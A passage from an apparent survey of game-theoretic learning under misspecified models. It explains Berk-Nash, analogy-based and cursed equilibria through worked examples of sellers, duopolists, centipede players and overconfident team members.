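Their example of a seller involves only one player, but it shows how the two conditions interact. The seller has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 68 and 20 respectively, so she should always charge 2. She believes that sales equal a − b × price plus random noise, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are 42 and 4, which both lie outside those ranges. For any a and b she considers possible, she expects to earn more at 10 if a is greater than 12b, and more at 2 if a is less than 12b.

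If she always charged 10, she would sell 2 units a round. Several lines in her model fit this perfectly, from an intercept of 33 with a slope of 3.1 to an intercept of 37 with a slope of 3.5. Under any of them, she would expect to sell at least 26.8 units at a price of 2 and earn at least 53.6 instead of 20, so she would not keep charging 10.

If she always charged 2, she would sell 34 units a round. The only line in her model that fits this has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 3. Based on that line, she would expect to sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100 instead of 68, so she would not keep charging 2 either.

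In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and believes that the intercept is 40 and the slope is 10/3. Given an intercept of 40, which is as high as her model allows, her sales at 2 imply a slope of 3 and her sales at 10 imply a slope of 3.8. The best-fitting slope is a weighted average of these. With noise of this kind, minimising the divergence means minimising the average squared forecast error. An error in the slope is multiplied by the price in the sales forecast, so each round counts in proportion to the square of its price, and a round at 10 counts 25 times as much as a round at 2. Out of 36 rounds, 35 have a weight of 4 and one has a weight of 100, which gives

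b = (35 × 4 × 3 + 100 × 3.8) / (35 × 4 + 100) = 800/240 = 10/3.

With this slope, a equals 12b exactly, and she is indifferent between the two prices.

| Price | Actual average sales | Actual average revenue | Sales she expects | Revenue she expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 68 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 6.7 | 66.7 |

Charging 10 more often would raise her estimate of the slope and make 10 look worse than 2, and charging it less often would do the opposite. In a simplified version where she is certain that the intercept is 40 and learns only the slope, Esponda and Pouzo show that this feedback brings her to the equilibrium from any starting point.

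Unlike the entrant who stays out of a market for fear of a price war, this seller keeps trying both prices and sees the results of each. Her sales forecasts are wrong at both prices, but her revenue averages (35 × 68 + 20)/36 = 66.7, as she expects. Her revenue matches her expectation because the slope that minimises squared error makes the forecast errors, weighted by price, average zero, and revenue is price times sales. If she checked only her total revenue, she would notice nothing wrong. A record of sales at each price would show the problem at once, but she has no reason to keep one if she never doubts her model.

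### A false theory that leaves policy unchanged

The government mentioned earlier, which overlooks the fact that only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, can now be examined in detail. It chooses a target x for inflation, and the public chooses a forecast f. Actual inflation, e, is x plus a random shock. Unemployment is

U = u* − λ(e − f) + a random shock,

where u* is its normal level and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The government wants to keep inflation and unemployment low, and its payoff is −(U² + e²). The public forecasts correctly, so f = x.

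The government believes that U = θ1 − θ2e plus a shock, and that the public's forecast f has no effect. But as long as f stays the same, the true equation also has this form, because λf is part of the intercept. The government's equation therefore fits perfectly when θ2 = λ and θ1 = u* + λf.

Suppose that u* is 5% and λ is 0.5. If the public expects 2.5% inflation, the government estimates that U = 6.25 − 0.5e. It chooses x to minimise (6.25 − 0.5x)² + x², which gives x = 2.5, so the public's forecast is right and unemployment averages 5%. A government with the correct theory that takes the public's forecast of 2.5% as given faces the same equation and makes the same choice. In general, both governments choose x = λu*, which is the Nash equilibrium.

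The two governments would disagree about the effect of a change that the public anticipated. If the public came to expect zero inflation, unemployment would still average 5%, and the government would be better off. A government with the correct theory knows this, but one with the wrong theory thinks that zero inflation would mean 6.25% unemployment. The correct theory would help only if the rules of the game changed, because in this game the government chooses at the same time as the public and cannot make a binding promise.

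Whether a false theory changes behaviour depends on which parameters it allows a person to estimate. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a person who decides how hard to work under a progressive income tax, where the rate on extra income rises with income. If she believes that tax is a fixed share of income, she learns the average rate, mistakes it for the rate on extra income, and works too much. If she instead believes in a straight-line schedule with an unknown intercept and slope, she works the optimal amount, provided the random part of her income is normally distributed. She is still wrong about the whole schedule, but the extra parameter lets her learn the correct expected rate on extra income at the effort she chooses.

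### A duopolist who is certain of the wrong slope

Now suppose that each firm in the duopoly believes that the price equals a − b × its own output, plus noise. It is certain of b and learns only a, which covers both the strength of demand and the rival's output. Suppose too that normally distributed shocks with mean zero really do affect the price, so that no single price can refute the firm's model. Here too, the best-fitting belief minimises the average squared error, so the best estimate of a is the average price plus b times the firm's average output. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) uses the same equivalence between best fit and least squared error for games between many players in a network. A firm with this estimate of a produces a/(2b). If both firms have the same b, each produces 1/(2 + b), the same quantity as when the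 belief was merely untested. With b = 2, a is 1 and each firm produces 1/4.

The difference appears when output varies. Suppose that both firms vary their output randomly and independently around 1/4. A firm that was unsure about b would then correct its estimate to 1, and if both did so, output would move to the Nash quantity. A firm that is certain that b = 2 uses the same data only to estimate a. When it produces 3/8, it expects a price of 1/4, sees 3/8 on average, and concludes that demand was strong that day. When it produces 1/8, it expects 3/4, sees 5/8 on average, and concludes that demand was weak. These errors cancel out, so its estimate of a stays at 1 and its output stays centred on 1/4. Larger or more frequent variation would not correct its belief about b.

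Certainty about something false can also lead a player away from a correct belief about something else. Kaji and colleagues contrast their results with a 2018 model by Heidhues and colleagues, in which a person is certain of a wrong view of his own ability (the intercept) and learns the slope. In the advertising example from the previous section, actual sales average 10 + 10x, and the firm chooses an effort x equal to its estimate of the slope. Suppose the firm is certain that the intercept is 26 but starts with the correct slope of 10. It chooses x = 10, expects sales of 126 and gets 110. Because it doesn't question the intercept, it concludes that the slope is (110 − 26)/10 = 8.4. If it bases each new estimate on its latest results, it next arrives at about 8.1 and eventually settles at 8, where its sales forecast of 90 is correct.

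### When the equilibrium is Nash or self-confirming

Berk-Nash equilibrium includes the two older concepts as special cases. Esponda and Pouzo call a game correctly specified if every player's model contains the true probabilities, whatever strategies the players use. They call it strongly identified if all the candidates that best fit a player's data make the same predictions about every action available to her. In a weakly identified game, the best-fitting candidates need to make the same predictions only about the actions she takes.

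If the model contains the truth, the smallest possible divergence is zero, so every best-fitting candidate perfectly predicts the consequences of the actions the player takes. Her belief may still be wrong about actions she does not take. Every Berk-Nash equilibrium of a correctly specified game is therefore self-confirming. If the game is also strongly identified, the best-fitting candidates are correct about all actions, so her strategy is a best reply to the opponent's actual strategy and the equilibrium is Nash.

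The duopoly can fall into any of these cases. If firms consider every value of a and b but never vary their output, they can be in a self-confirming equilibrium with b = 2. If they vary output independently, the data identify the slope and the result is the Nash equilibrium. If they are certain that b = 2, their models exclude the true value of b, and neither conclusion follows.

Although the government's theory is false, the inflation game is correctly specified, because for any fixed public forecast some version of that theory gives the right probabilities. The random shocks to inflation also make the game strongly identified, because they let the government see how unemployment changes with surprise inflation. Without them, inflation would never vary, and the government could believe in any slope θ2 by choosing θ1 to match, and would then set inflation at θ2u*. A government that wrongly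 thought inflation had no effect on unemployment would choose zero inflation, and with normal unemployment at 5% it would do better than one that knew the true slope.

Esponda and Pouzo show that their Berk-Nash equilibrium also includes fully cursed equilibrium and analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in which players average over parts of their opponent's behaviour.

### When play leads to equilibrium

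Esponda and Pouzo justify the concept by proving that if players' strategies converge as they learn, the limit must be a Berk-Nash equilibrium of the game with small random payoff disturbances. In their main model, players consider only the current round's payoff, and each round a disturbance that only the player herself sees changes how much each of her actions is worth to her. These disturbances make the probability that a player like the seller charges 10 change smoothly with her belief. Without them, she would jump from one price to the other whenever her belief crossed the point of indifference.

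The first step of the proof extends Berk's theorem to data that the players generate themselves. If their behaviour converges, their beliefs concentrate on the candidates that best fit the limiting behaviour. Since strategies change smoothly with beliefs, the limiting strategies must be optimal for some belief over these candidates. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that even when behaviour does not converge, beliefs concentrate on candidates that come close to the best fit for the actions taken so far.

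The theorem does not guarantee that play converges, and some Berk-Nash equilibria are out of reach for players who always optimise, whatever beliefs they start with. Esponda and Pouzo prove a weaker converse by allowing players to make mistakes that shrink to nothing over time. If the game is weakly identified at an equilibrium, there are starting beliefs that rule out no candidate, and rules of behaviour with vanishing mistakes, under which play converges to that equilibrium with probability one. The players start out convinced that the equilibrium strategy is right and keep to it unless they see strong evidence against it, and their data increasingly support it. Without weak identification, this argument can fail because beliefs may keep moving between equally good candidates that make different predictions, as in the example with 25% and 75%. The converse shows that an equilibrium can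 be a long-run outcome, but gives little reason to expect it, because the starting beliefs and mistakes are chosen to suit that equilibrium.

The main theorem also covers players who care about future payoffs, if the game is weakly identified. Once beliefs have settled in such a game, the player learns nothing new from the equilibrium action. Any other action might give her useful information, and information cannot reduce her expected payoff. If she still prefers the equilibrium action, it must be the better choice for the current round alone. These players still do not try to influence their opponents' later actions.

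### Objections to the assumptions

One technical requirement is that if a player's model includes a theory that rules out something that can happen, it must also include nearly identical theories that allow it. Esponda and Pouzo give an example where this requirement fails. Action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time. A player considers only two theories. In the first, A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time. In the second, both succeed a quarter of the time. Given her payoffs, she would choose A under the first theory and B under the second. No Berk-Nash equilibrium exists. If she plays A with any positive probability, its occasional successes rule out the first theory, so she would choose B. If she always plays B, the first theory fits best, so she would choose A.

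Her behaviour can nonetheless settle down. If A succeeds once, she becomes certain that both actions succeed a quarter of the time, and she plays B from then on. B keeps succeeding three times as often as she expects, but she has ruled out the only other theory she considered. The technical requirement excludes such cases, although they are extreme examples of the persistence that Berk-Nash equilibrium is meant to explain.

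Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, raises the broader objection that players in a Berk-Nash equilibrium are unaware that the whole set of candidates might be wrong, and have no aversion to that possibility. Formenti proposes an equilibrium concept for players who treat their conjectures as approximations and give some weight to probabilities outside their model. Such a player may avoid an action that looks best under her conjecture if a small error in that conjecture would greatly reduce the action's payoff. Some mixed-strategy Nash equilibria can therefore fail to be self-confirming for these players, who do not fully trust their conjectures even when they are correct.

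The theory also leaves open where the wrong model comes from. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) notes that most papers in this line of research take the misspecification as given. An analyst could therefore explain many kinds of behaviour by choosing a suitable model. Esponda and Pouzo argue that it is still better to specify the player's misunderstanding and derive her belief from it than to assume the belief directly. Their example is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance. Performances are independent, so students who do badly tend to do better next time and students who do well tend to do worse. The instructor overlooks this and attributes the changes to her praise or criticism.

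If performances follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and she criticises everyone below 0, she concludes that criticism improves the next performance by about 0.8 and praise reduces it by the same amount. She therefore starts criticising some above-average students too, which changes her data. If she criticises everyone below 1, the apparent benefit of criticism falls to about 0.3, while the apparent harm from praise rises to about 1.5. An analyst who assumed that she always overvalues criticism by 0.8 would be wrong about her belief once she changed her cutoff.

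These equilibria can be difficult to find in practice. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, study a single decision maker whose actions also affect the situations she will face later. They prove that an equilibrium exists under conditions that include those situations occurring with stable long-run frequencies. But a search that alternates between updating her belief and updating her behaviour can be unstable, because a small change in her belief can make her best action jump and because she may have several best actions. Zhu and Han therefore add a term to her objective that rewards some randomness in her choices, so that her behaviour changes smoothly with her belief.

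## Beliefs that average over the opponent's behaviour

A player's model can be wrong because it assumes the opponent behaves the same way in different situations. She may know exactly how often he cooperates, accepts offers or tells the truth overall, but not how this depends on the situation or on what he knows. Her belief then matches his average behaviour but can still lead her to choose badly.

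### Analogy classes

The economist Philippe Jehiel built an equilibrium concept on this idea for games in which players move in turn. In analogy-based expectation equilibrium, which Jehiel (2005), in *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, introduced, a player sorts the points at which her opponent has to decide into groups called analogy classes. She knows how often he takes each action in a class as a whole, and she expects him to act with those frequencies at every point in the class. For a class C, she believes that he takes action a with probability

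β(a) = [sum over points n in C of P(n) × σ(a | n)] / [sum over points n in C of P(n)],

where P(n) is the probability that play reaches n and σ(a | n) is the true probability that he chooses a there. In equilibrium, each player best-replies to such a belief, and the averages are the ones that their play actually produces. Points that play reaches often count for more, so a player extrapolates from common situations to rare ones. If every point has a class to itself, her expectations are simply correct.

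Averaging can sustain cooperation in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take four fifths of a pot and leave the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 5 and doubles with each pass. The game ends when a player takes. If both players pass at every turn, it ends after four decisions, and player 1 gets four fifths of the final pot of 80.

| Decision | Who decides | Payoffs if that player takes (player 1, player 2) |
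|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 4, 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 2, 8 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 16, 4 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 8, 32 |
| Nobody takes | – | 64, 16 |

At the last decision, player 2 does better by taking, since 32 is more than 16. If player 1 foresees this, she takes at the third decision, since 16 is more than 8. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, so player 1 takes at once and gets 4.

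Now suppose that each player puts all of the other's decisions into one class, and that play runs to the last decision, where player 2 takes. Player 2 passes once and takes once in every game, so player 1 believes that he takes with probability 1/2 at each of his decisions. At the third decision, she can take 16, but she expects 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 64 = 36 from passing. At the first decision, she can take 4, but she expects 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 36 = 19 from passing, so she passes both times. Player 2 correctly expects her always to pass, so he passes at the second decision and takes 32 at the fourth. The players' beliefs match the average behaviour that these choices produce, so this is an equilibrium. Player 1 gets 8, although she could have had 16 by taking at the third decision.

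Taking at once is also an equilibrium, but if the players don't randomise, play cannot end at the second or third decision. If player 1 always took at the third, the only choice anyone would see player 2 make would be to pass at the second. Player 1 would then expect him to pass at the fourth as well, and so would pass at the third in the hope of 64. In the survey *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) notes that the pattern holds in longer games, where players take early or very late but not in the middle.

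An opponent who understands the averaging can exploit it. Jehiel describes a model, developed with David Ettinger, in which an expert advises the same person several times and one occasion matters more than the others. Some experts always tell the truth, while others want to mislead. The listener knows how truthful each kind is on average, but not when the dishonest ones lie. Suppose half of all experts are honest, and the rest tell the truth four times, then lie on the fifth, crucial occasion. Dishonest experts are truthful 80% of the time, so four true statements multiply the listener's odds that the expert is honest by 1/0.8⁴, or about 2.4. She now thinks the expert is honest with probability 71%, and expects the fifth statement to be true with probability 94%. Both probabilities are really 50%, because both kinds of expert always tell the truth on the first four occasions.

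### Neglecting what the opponent knows

Sometimes an opponent's behaviour varies with his private information. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, study players who correctly predict how often an opponent takes each action but underestimate how much his actions depend on what he knows. Game theorists call each possible state of a player's private information a type. A player whose degree of cursedness is χ, a number between 0 and 1, believes that an opponent of type t takes action a with probability

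χ × (average probability of a over all types) + (1 − χ) × (true probability of a for type t).

At χ = 0 her belief is correct, and at χ = 1, called full cursedness, she sees no link between actions and types. Averaged over all types, her belief gives the true frequency of a for any χ, so counting the opponent's actions will never reveal the error. But when χ is above 0, she draws the wrong inference about the opponent's type from an action, because she gives each type a probability equal to χ times her prior plus 1 − χ times the posterior from Bayes' rule.

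In Eyster and Rabin's example, a buyer can get a used car for $1,000. Half of such cars are worthless, and the rest are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which kind he has and agrees to sell only if it is worthless. A buyer with cursedness χ thinks that a car offered for sale is good with probability χ/2, so she expects it to be worth $1,500χ to her. If χ is above 2/3, she buys, and always gets a worthless car. If nobody's payoff depends on another player's type, cursed players behave as players with correct beliefs would.

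### One trade, three offers

The effect of this neglect depends on what the player sees. Suppose a seller owns an object worth v to him and v + 0.4 to a buyer. He knows v, but she knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes a single offer p, and he accepts if p is above v. An offer of p therefore succeeds with probability p, and v averages p/2 among the objects she buys.

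A buyer who understands this expects a profit of p × (p/2 + 0.4 − p), which is largest at p = 0.4.

The next case is a fully cursed buyer who learns v after every round, whether or not she bought. She knows that v averages 0.5, so an average object is worth 0.9 to her, and she knows how often each offer succeeds. But she treats acceptance as unrelated to v. She therefore maximises p × (0.9 − p) and offers 0.45.

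In 2008 Ignacio Esponda proposed a different concept, naive behavioral equilibrium, for a buyer who learns v only when she buys. She treats the objects she has bought as representative of all objects, without realising that only sellers of poor objects accept low offers. If she has been offering 0.4, her purchases have an average v of 0.2 and are worth 0.6 to her on average. She then maximises p × (0.6 − p) and offers 0.3. At that price her purchases are worth only 0.55 on average, so she lowers her offer to 0.275, and so on. Her offers settle where p = (p/2 + 0.4)/2, at 4/15, or about 0.267.

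| Buyer | Offer | Profit she expects | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Fully cursed, sees every v | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.079 |
| Neglects selection, sees v only after a trade | 0.267 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Both mistaken buyers ignore the same link, but one offers too much and the other too little because they disagree about the value of the objects that extra sellers would bring if the offer were slightly higher. At an offer of 0.4, those objects have v just above 0.4. The cursed buyer thinks their v averages 0.5, so she raises her offer. The other buyer thinks it averages 0.2, like that of her past purchases, so she lowers hers.

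Full cursedness doesn't always lead to overpaying. For a general gain from trade b, Jehiel gives the buyer's offer as b with correct beliefs, (2b + 1)/4 with full cursedness and 2b/3 with selection neglect. If b is 0.8, the correct offer is 0.8, but a fully cursed buyer offers only 0.65 because she underestimates the quality of the extra objects that sellers would part with at the higher price.

### Why repetition may not correct these beliefs

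More data of the same kind cannot correct a belief that matches a true average. The cursed buyer will find that v averages 0.5 and that an offer of 0.45 succeeds 45% of the time, however long she keeps records. Both averages are correct, but she mistakenly treats v as unrelated to whether the offer succeeds.

She could still discover it by looking at her own purchases, which are worth 0.625 to her on average when she expects 0.9. The buyer who neglects selection can't discover her error this way, because at her usual offer her purchases are worth exactly what she expects. Experimenting might not help her either. If she offered 0.4 for many rounds, she would find that her purchases were worth more than before, conclude that objects in general were better than she had thought, and then gradually lower her offer back towards 0.267.

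The centipede player also has evidence against her belief, because she expects 19 on average from passing at the start but gets 8 every time. Jehiel's account of learning avoids this difficulty because nobody plays twice. Each newcomer receives statistics about earlier games that give only a total for each class, plays a best reply to them, and adds one more game to the record. The steady states of this process are exactly the analogy-based expectation equilibria, although Jehiel leaves open when the process will reach one.

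Many beliefs about how the opponent behaves at particular points could fit the same class totals. Jehiel argues that players adopt the simplest, which is that the opponent behaves the same way throughout the class. This makes the concept more selective than self-confirming equilibrium, which allows any belief that fits the feedback. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but players who use the simplest belief may have a reason to depart from a Nash equilibrium.

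The newcomer explanation fits firms or traders who rely on published statistics better than it fits two people who meet every week. Something else has to explain why the belief persists between those two. Jehiel notes that even someone who plays repeatedly may observe her own results late and with a lot of noise. She may also be certain that her opponent does not distinguish between the situations in a class, in which case her model is misspecified.

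### The same beliefs as best fits

Esponda and Pouzo use this certainty to bring the averaging concepts into their framework. Suppose that after every round a player sees both the opponent's action and the state of the world, but considers only theories in which the opponent behaves the same way throughout each class. They prove that the Berk-Nash equilibria of such a game are exactly its analogy-based expectation equilibria. In the centipede game, for example, player 1 looks for a single probability q that player 2 takes. Player 2 takes at half of his decisions, so the average log-likelihood of the data is ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals the class average, 1/2.

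Full cursedness is the special case in which a player's classes match her own private information. She allows for the opponent's behaviour to depend on what she knows, but not on anything that only he knows. The buyer in the trade has no private information, so she uses a single class. If she believes that v and the seller's decision are independent and sees every v, she is fully cursed. If she believes they are independent but sees v only after a trade, her best-fitting belief is the one in Esponda's earlier concept.

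Players can thus form class averages because their data are coarse or because their model is rigid, and the remedy depends on the cause. Separate statistics for each decision in the centipede game would correct the beliefs of a newcomer who had seen only totals, but a player who was certain that the distinction between decisions was irrelevant would add the statistics together again.

Intermediate values of χ are harder to explain by learning. To form the belief in Eyster and Rabin's formula, a player has to combine the average behaviour with the true behaviour of each type. Jehiel objects that a player who knows how each type behaves could best-reply to that, while a player who knows only the average has no data that would lead her to this particular mixture. To get around this problem, Topi Miettinen reinterprets partial cursedness as an analogy-based expectation equilibrium of an enlarged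 game, and Ran Spiegler imagines players who receive both coarse and fine statistics and blend the two. Jehiel replies that the enlarged game corresponds to no natural kind of feedback, and that players would not usually have both sets of statistics.

χ also does not represent the share of naive people in a population. In the used-car example, a buyer with χ = 0.5 values the car at $750 and refuses it. If half of all buyers were fully cursed and the rest had correct beliefs, the cursed half would value it at $1,500 and buy. Eyster and Rabin see cursedness as a failure to think through how other people use their information, rather than as a result of learning. Someone could plausibly fail at this only partly, but their account does not explain why the failure would last once people gained experience.

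### Where the classes come from

*Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022), a paper on a rival concept, points out that Jehiel's concept gives no specific way to choose the classes, and proposes estimating players' beliefs from data instead. The choice of classes can substantially change a player's behaviour. Suppose that the buyer in the trade divides objects into two classes, those with v below 0.5 and those with v above it, and learns how sellers in each class respond to offers. For offers up to 0.5, only sellers in the lower class accept. Their objects have an average v of 0.25, so she maximises p × (0.65 − p) and offers 0.325. With a single class she offered 0.45, which was too high. Her new offer is too low, and it reduces her actual profit from 0.079 to 0.077.

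Jehiel answers that when the classes reflect the statistics people actually receive, they are part of the situation, like the players' information, and the modeller can look them up. If nobody knows which statistics people receive, he says, a researcher can check which conclusions hold for many possible groupings, though he concedes that little such work exists. The first answer is convincing for an auction site that publishes past bids without the bidders' names. It is weaker under two other interpretations he allows, in which the classes stand for what people happen to notice or for how they simplify a complicated record.

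*Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026) instead ties the classes to membership of social groups, and shows that its equilibrium is then equivalent to Jehiel's. In *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium* (Jehiel and Weber, 2025), players sort many games into a fixed number of classes to make their prediction errors as small as possible. The grouping affects how people play, which in turn affects which grouping predicts best. In some environments, if everyone used the same grouping, a different one would predict their behaviour better, so equilibrium requires a mixture of groupings. In others, several groupings can each sustain themselves, and people facing the same games can go on holding different beliefs.

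People may also use broad classes because an average over a few observations is unreliable. This reason weakens as data improve. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026) considers players who have a set of possible groupings and learn from a noisy sample. As the noise vanishes, play converges to a Nash equilibrium if each player's finest grouping puts every type in its own class. A player who cannot make such fine distinctions may keep averaging however good her data become. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* instead evaluates each way of grouping by the payoffs it earns. Under this criterion, averaging can spread even among players who could avoid it.

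## When two players with wrong models learn at once

The equilibria described so far are points where learning can stop. Two learners may never reach one, because each keeps changing the evidence the other learns from. In the duopoly, whether the firms reach one depends on how they use past prices.

### Two ways to learn from prices

Suppose again that each firm is certain of its price effect b and learns only the intercept a. Its model leaves out the rival's output, so its estimate of a has to account for the effect of that output. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* mentions work on this mistake by Arrow and Green in 1973 and by Kirman in 1975, who studied firms that estimate demand but leave out competitors' prices.

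A firm that believes the intercept is a produces a/(2b). After selling q at a price of p, it can explain the price exactly with an intercept of p + bq. If it relies on the latest price alone, its next output is therefore (p + bq)/(2b). When both firms produce q, the price is 1 − 2q (leaving out random shocks), and this becomes

next q = 1/(2b) + q × (b − 2)/(2b).

The steady state is 1/(2 + b), as before, and each round multiplies the distance from it by (b − 2)/(2b). The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The factor is always below 1/2, and it is above −1 only if b − 2 > −2b, or b > 2/3. If the firms start with different outputs, the gap between their outputs halves every round for any b, so the condition is still b > 2/3.

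With the correct b of 1, the factor is −1/2 and the firms' outputs approach 1/3, alternating above and below it. With b = 1/2, the factor is −3/2. Firms that start at 0.41, just above their steady state of 0.4, next produce 0.385, then about 0.423, then about 0.366, and the swings keep growing. If the price cannot fall below zero, the firms end up alternating between 4/7 and 2/7. Each then earns about 0.061 a round on average, compared with 0.08 in the steady state. The swings grow because firms that think they barely affect the price respond strongly to any change in their estimate of demand, and both firms respond at once.

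Now suppose that each firm averages p + bq over all past rounds. The observation from round t moves the average by only 1/t of the difference between the two, so

next q = q + (1/t) × [1 − (2 + b)q]/(2b).

Each round now multiplies the distance from the steady state by 1 − k/t, where k = 1/2 + 1/b. If b is small, the first few factors can be large and negative, but once t exceeds k, every factor lies between 0 and 1. The distance then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t^k, which goes to zero for every positive b. With b = 1/2, the first four factors are −1.5, −0.25, 0.17 and 0.38, so the firms' outputs, which before swung ever more widely, now settle quickly. The gap between the two firms' outputs closes more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t, and random shocks to the price average out.

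Averaging is close to what a Bayesian firm does if it believes the intercept never changes. A firm that uses only the latest price acts as if demand started afresh every round. Both assumptions are wrong while the rival is still adjusting, but assuming a constant intercept becomes more accurate as play settles.

Neither kind of firm tries to steer the other's learning. Esponda and Pouzo note that a player who knew her opponent's learning rule could try to manipulate it. A model of such players would also have to specify what each believes about the other's beliefs, and so on without end.

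### Prices that never settle

Averaging does not always make behaviour settle down. In a 1991 paper, Yaw Nyarko introduced the seller who can charge only 2 or 10 and showed that her price never converges. In the version where she is certain that the intercept is 40, she prefers to charge 10 whenever her estimate of the slope is below 10/3. With the weights derived earlier, this happens exactly when her past rounds at 2 outnumber those at 10 by more than 35 to 1. Ignoring noise, she therefore charges 10 once, then 2 for about 35 rounds, and repeats this cycle forever. The share of rounds at 10 converges to 1/36, the probability of charging 10 in the mixed equilibrium, although she never randomises.

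*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* turns this observation into a general method for a single learner. After many rounds, how often she has taken each action nearly determines which beliefs fit her data, and those beliefs determine what she does next. Each further round changes the frequencies less, so their path comes to resemble a solution of a differential equation. The paper reports that if all solutions of that equation converge uniformly to one point, the frequencies converge to it with probability one, while in other cases even the frequencies never settle.

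The action itself settles under a stricter condition. Esponda and Pouzo call an equilibrium action uniformly strict if it is the only best reply to every belief that best fits the data it produces. If a learner with finitely many actions starts with beliefs close enough to these best-fitting ones, her play converges to the action with probability as close to one as desired. Only uniformly strict actions have this property. The entrant's choice to stay out for fear of a price war is not uniformly strict, because the belief that the incumbent would share the market fits his data just as well and would make him enter.

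Patience can also prevent convergence. Esponda and Pouzo cite work by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack in which a forward-looking player keeps seeing some benefit in experimenting and so never settles, although a player who cared only about the current round would. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, rank the theories a learner considers by how accurately they predict, and use this ranking to find when beliefs converge from every starting point and when only from some. Their results include cases where people learn from one another.

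### Misdirected learning

Convergence can make matters worse if it leads to a bad outcome. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows how a person who overestimates his own ability can come to blame disappointing results on something else, such as his teammates.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a man's ability is 10 and his teammates' quality is 20. The right amount of work to delegate equals the teammates' quality, and each unit too much or too little reduces the team's output by half a unit. He thinks his ability is 11 but starts with the correct view of his teammates. He delegates 20, expects an output of 31 and gets 30. Because he is sure of his own ability, he concludes that his teammates' quality is only 19.33 and that he delegated too much. He delegates 19.33, output falls to 29.67, and he lowers his estimate to 18.89.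 If he bases each estimate on the latest result, his estimate and the amount he delegates both settle at 18, where he expects an output of 29 and gets 29.

If he couldn't have changed how much he delegated, his estimate would have stayed at 19.33. But his response to the first disappointment lowers output further, and he takes this as more evidence against his teammates. The table shows where he ends up for different costs of delegating the wrong amount, and compares him with an underconfident man who thinks his ability is 9.

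| Cost per unit of wrong delegation | Overconfident: estimate of teammates | Overconfident: output | Underconfident: estimate of teammates | Underconfident: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 29 | 20.67 | 29.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 | 20.53 | 29.53 |

An overconfident person learns less accurately when his mistakes do more damage, because he has more bad results to explain. An underconfident person does better than he expects at first and delegates too much, but the resulting loss makes him revise his estimate back towards the truth. Heidhues and colleagues prove that an underconfident person's loss can never exceed the amount by which he underrates himself, while an overconfident person's loss can be any multiple of his error.

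Beliefs also provably converge under some regularity conditions. The learner eventually rules out extreme values of the unknown quality, which narrows the range of actions he might take. That lets him rule out more values, and the process repeats until only one is left. His forecast errors then match the true distribution of the noise, so comparing the two would not reveal his mistake. The mistake is harmless if ability and the unknown quality affect output only through some combination of the two, such as the team's total ability, because he then learns that combination correctly.

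### Two overconfident partners

*A multi-agent model of misspecified learning with overconfidence* (Ba and Gindin, 2023) studies two overconfident players who learn at the same time. Esponda and Pouzo present a version of this game in which players choose efforts e1 and e2, and average output is (α + e1 + e2 + e1e2) × θ, where α is ability and θ is the quality of the project. Suppose each player receives the whole output minus the square of her own effort, and α and θ are both 1. Players who know these values each choose an effort of 1.

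If one player is certain that α is 2, she attributes the disappointing output to the project. She ends up estimating θ at 0.76 and choosing an effort of 0.70, while her partner, who knows the truth, chooses 0.85. If both players make this mistake, each estimates θ at 0.70 and chooses an effort of only 0.54. When one partner works less, ability accounts for a larger share of the team's output, so the other partner's error about ability distorts her estimate of θ more.

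Ba and Gindin call learning mutually reinforcing when one player's response to her own overconfidence makes the other's belief less accurate. In other settings, that response makes the other's belief more accurate, so the players limit each other's errors. Each player's effort also helps her partner, but she ignores that benefit when choosing how hard to work. A little overconfidence that makes both work harder can therefore leave both better off.

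### Errors about the opponent's view

The partners above correctly predict each other's effort. Murooka and Yamamoto (2021), in *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players*, ask what changes if one player does not know that the other is biased. In their model, players cannot see each other's actions and instead predict them by working out the equilibrium of the game as they understand it.

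In the duopoly, suppose first that firm 1 knows the truth and also knows firm 2's error. Firm 2 is certain that the demand intercept is 1.3, when it is actually 1, and learns how steeply the price falls with total output. It starts with the correct slope of 1, so it produces 0.533 while firm 1 cuts back to 0.233. Firm 2 earns 0.124, more than the 0.111 it would earn with correct beliefs. But the price is 0.233, not the 0.533 it expected, so it concludes that demand is steeper than it thought. In the long run, firm 2 believes the slope is about 1.48, produces only 0.253 and earns 0.094, less than it would with correct beliefs, while firm 1 earns 0.140.

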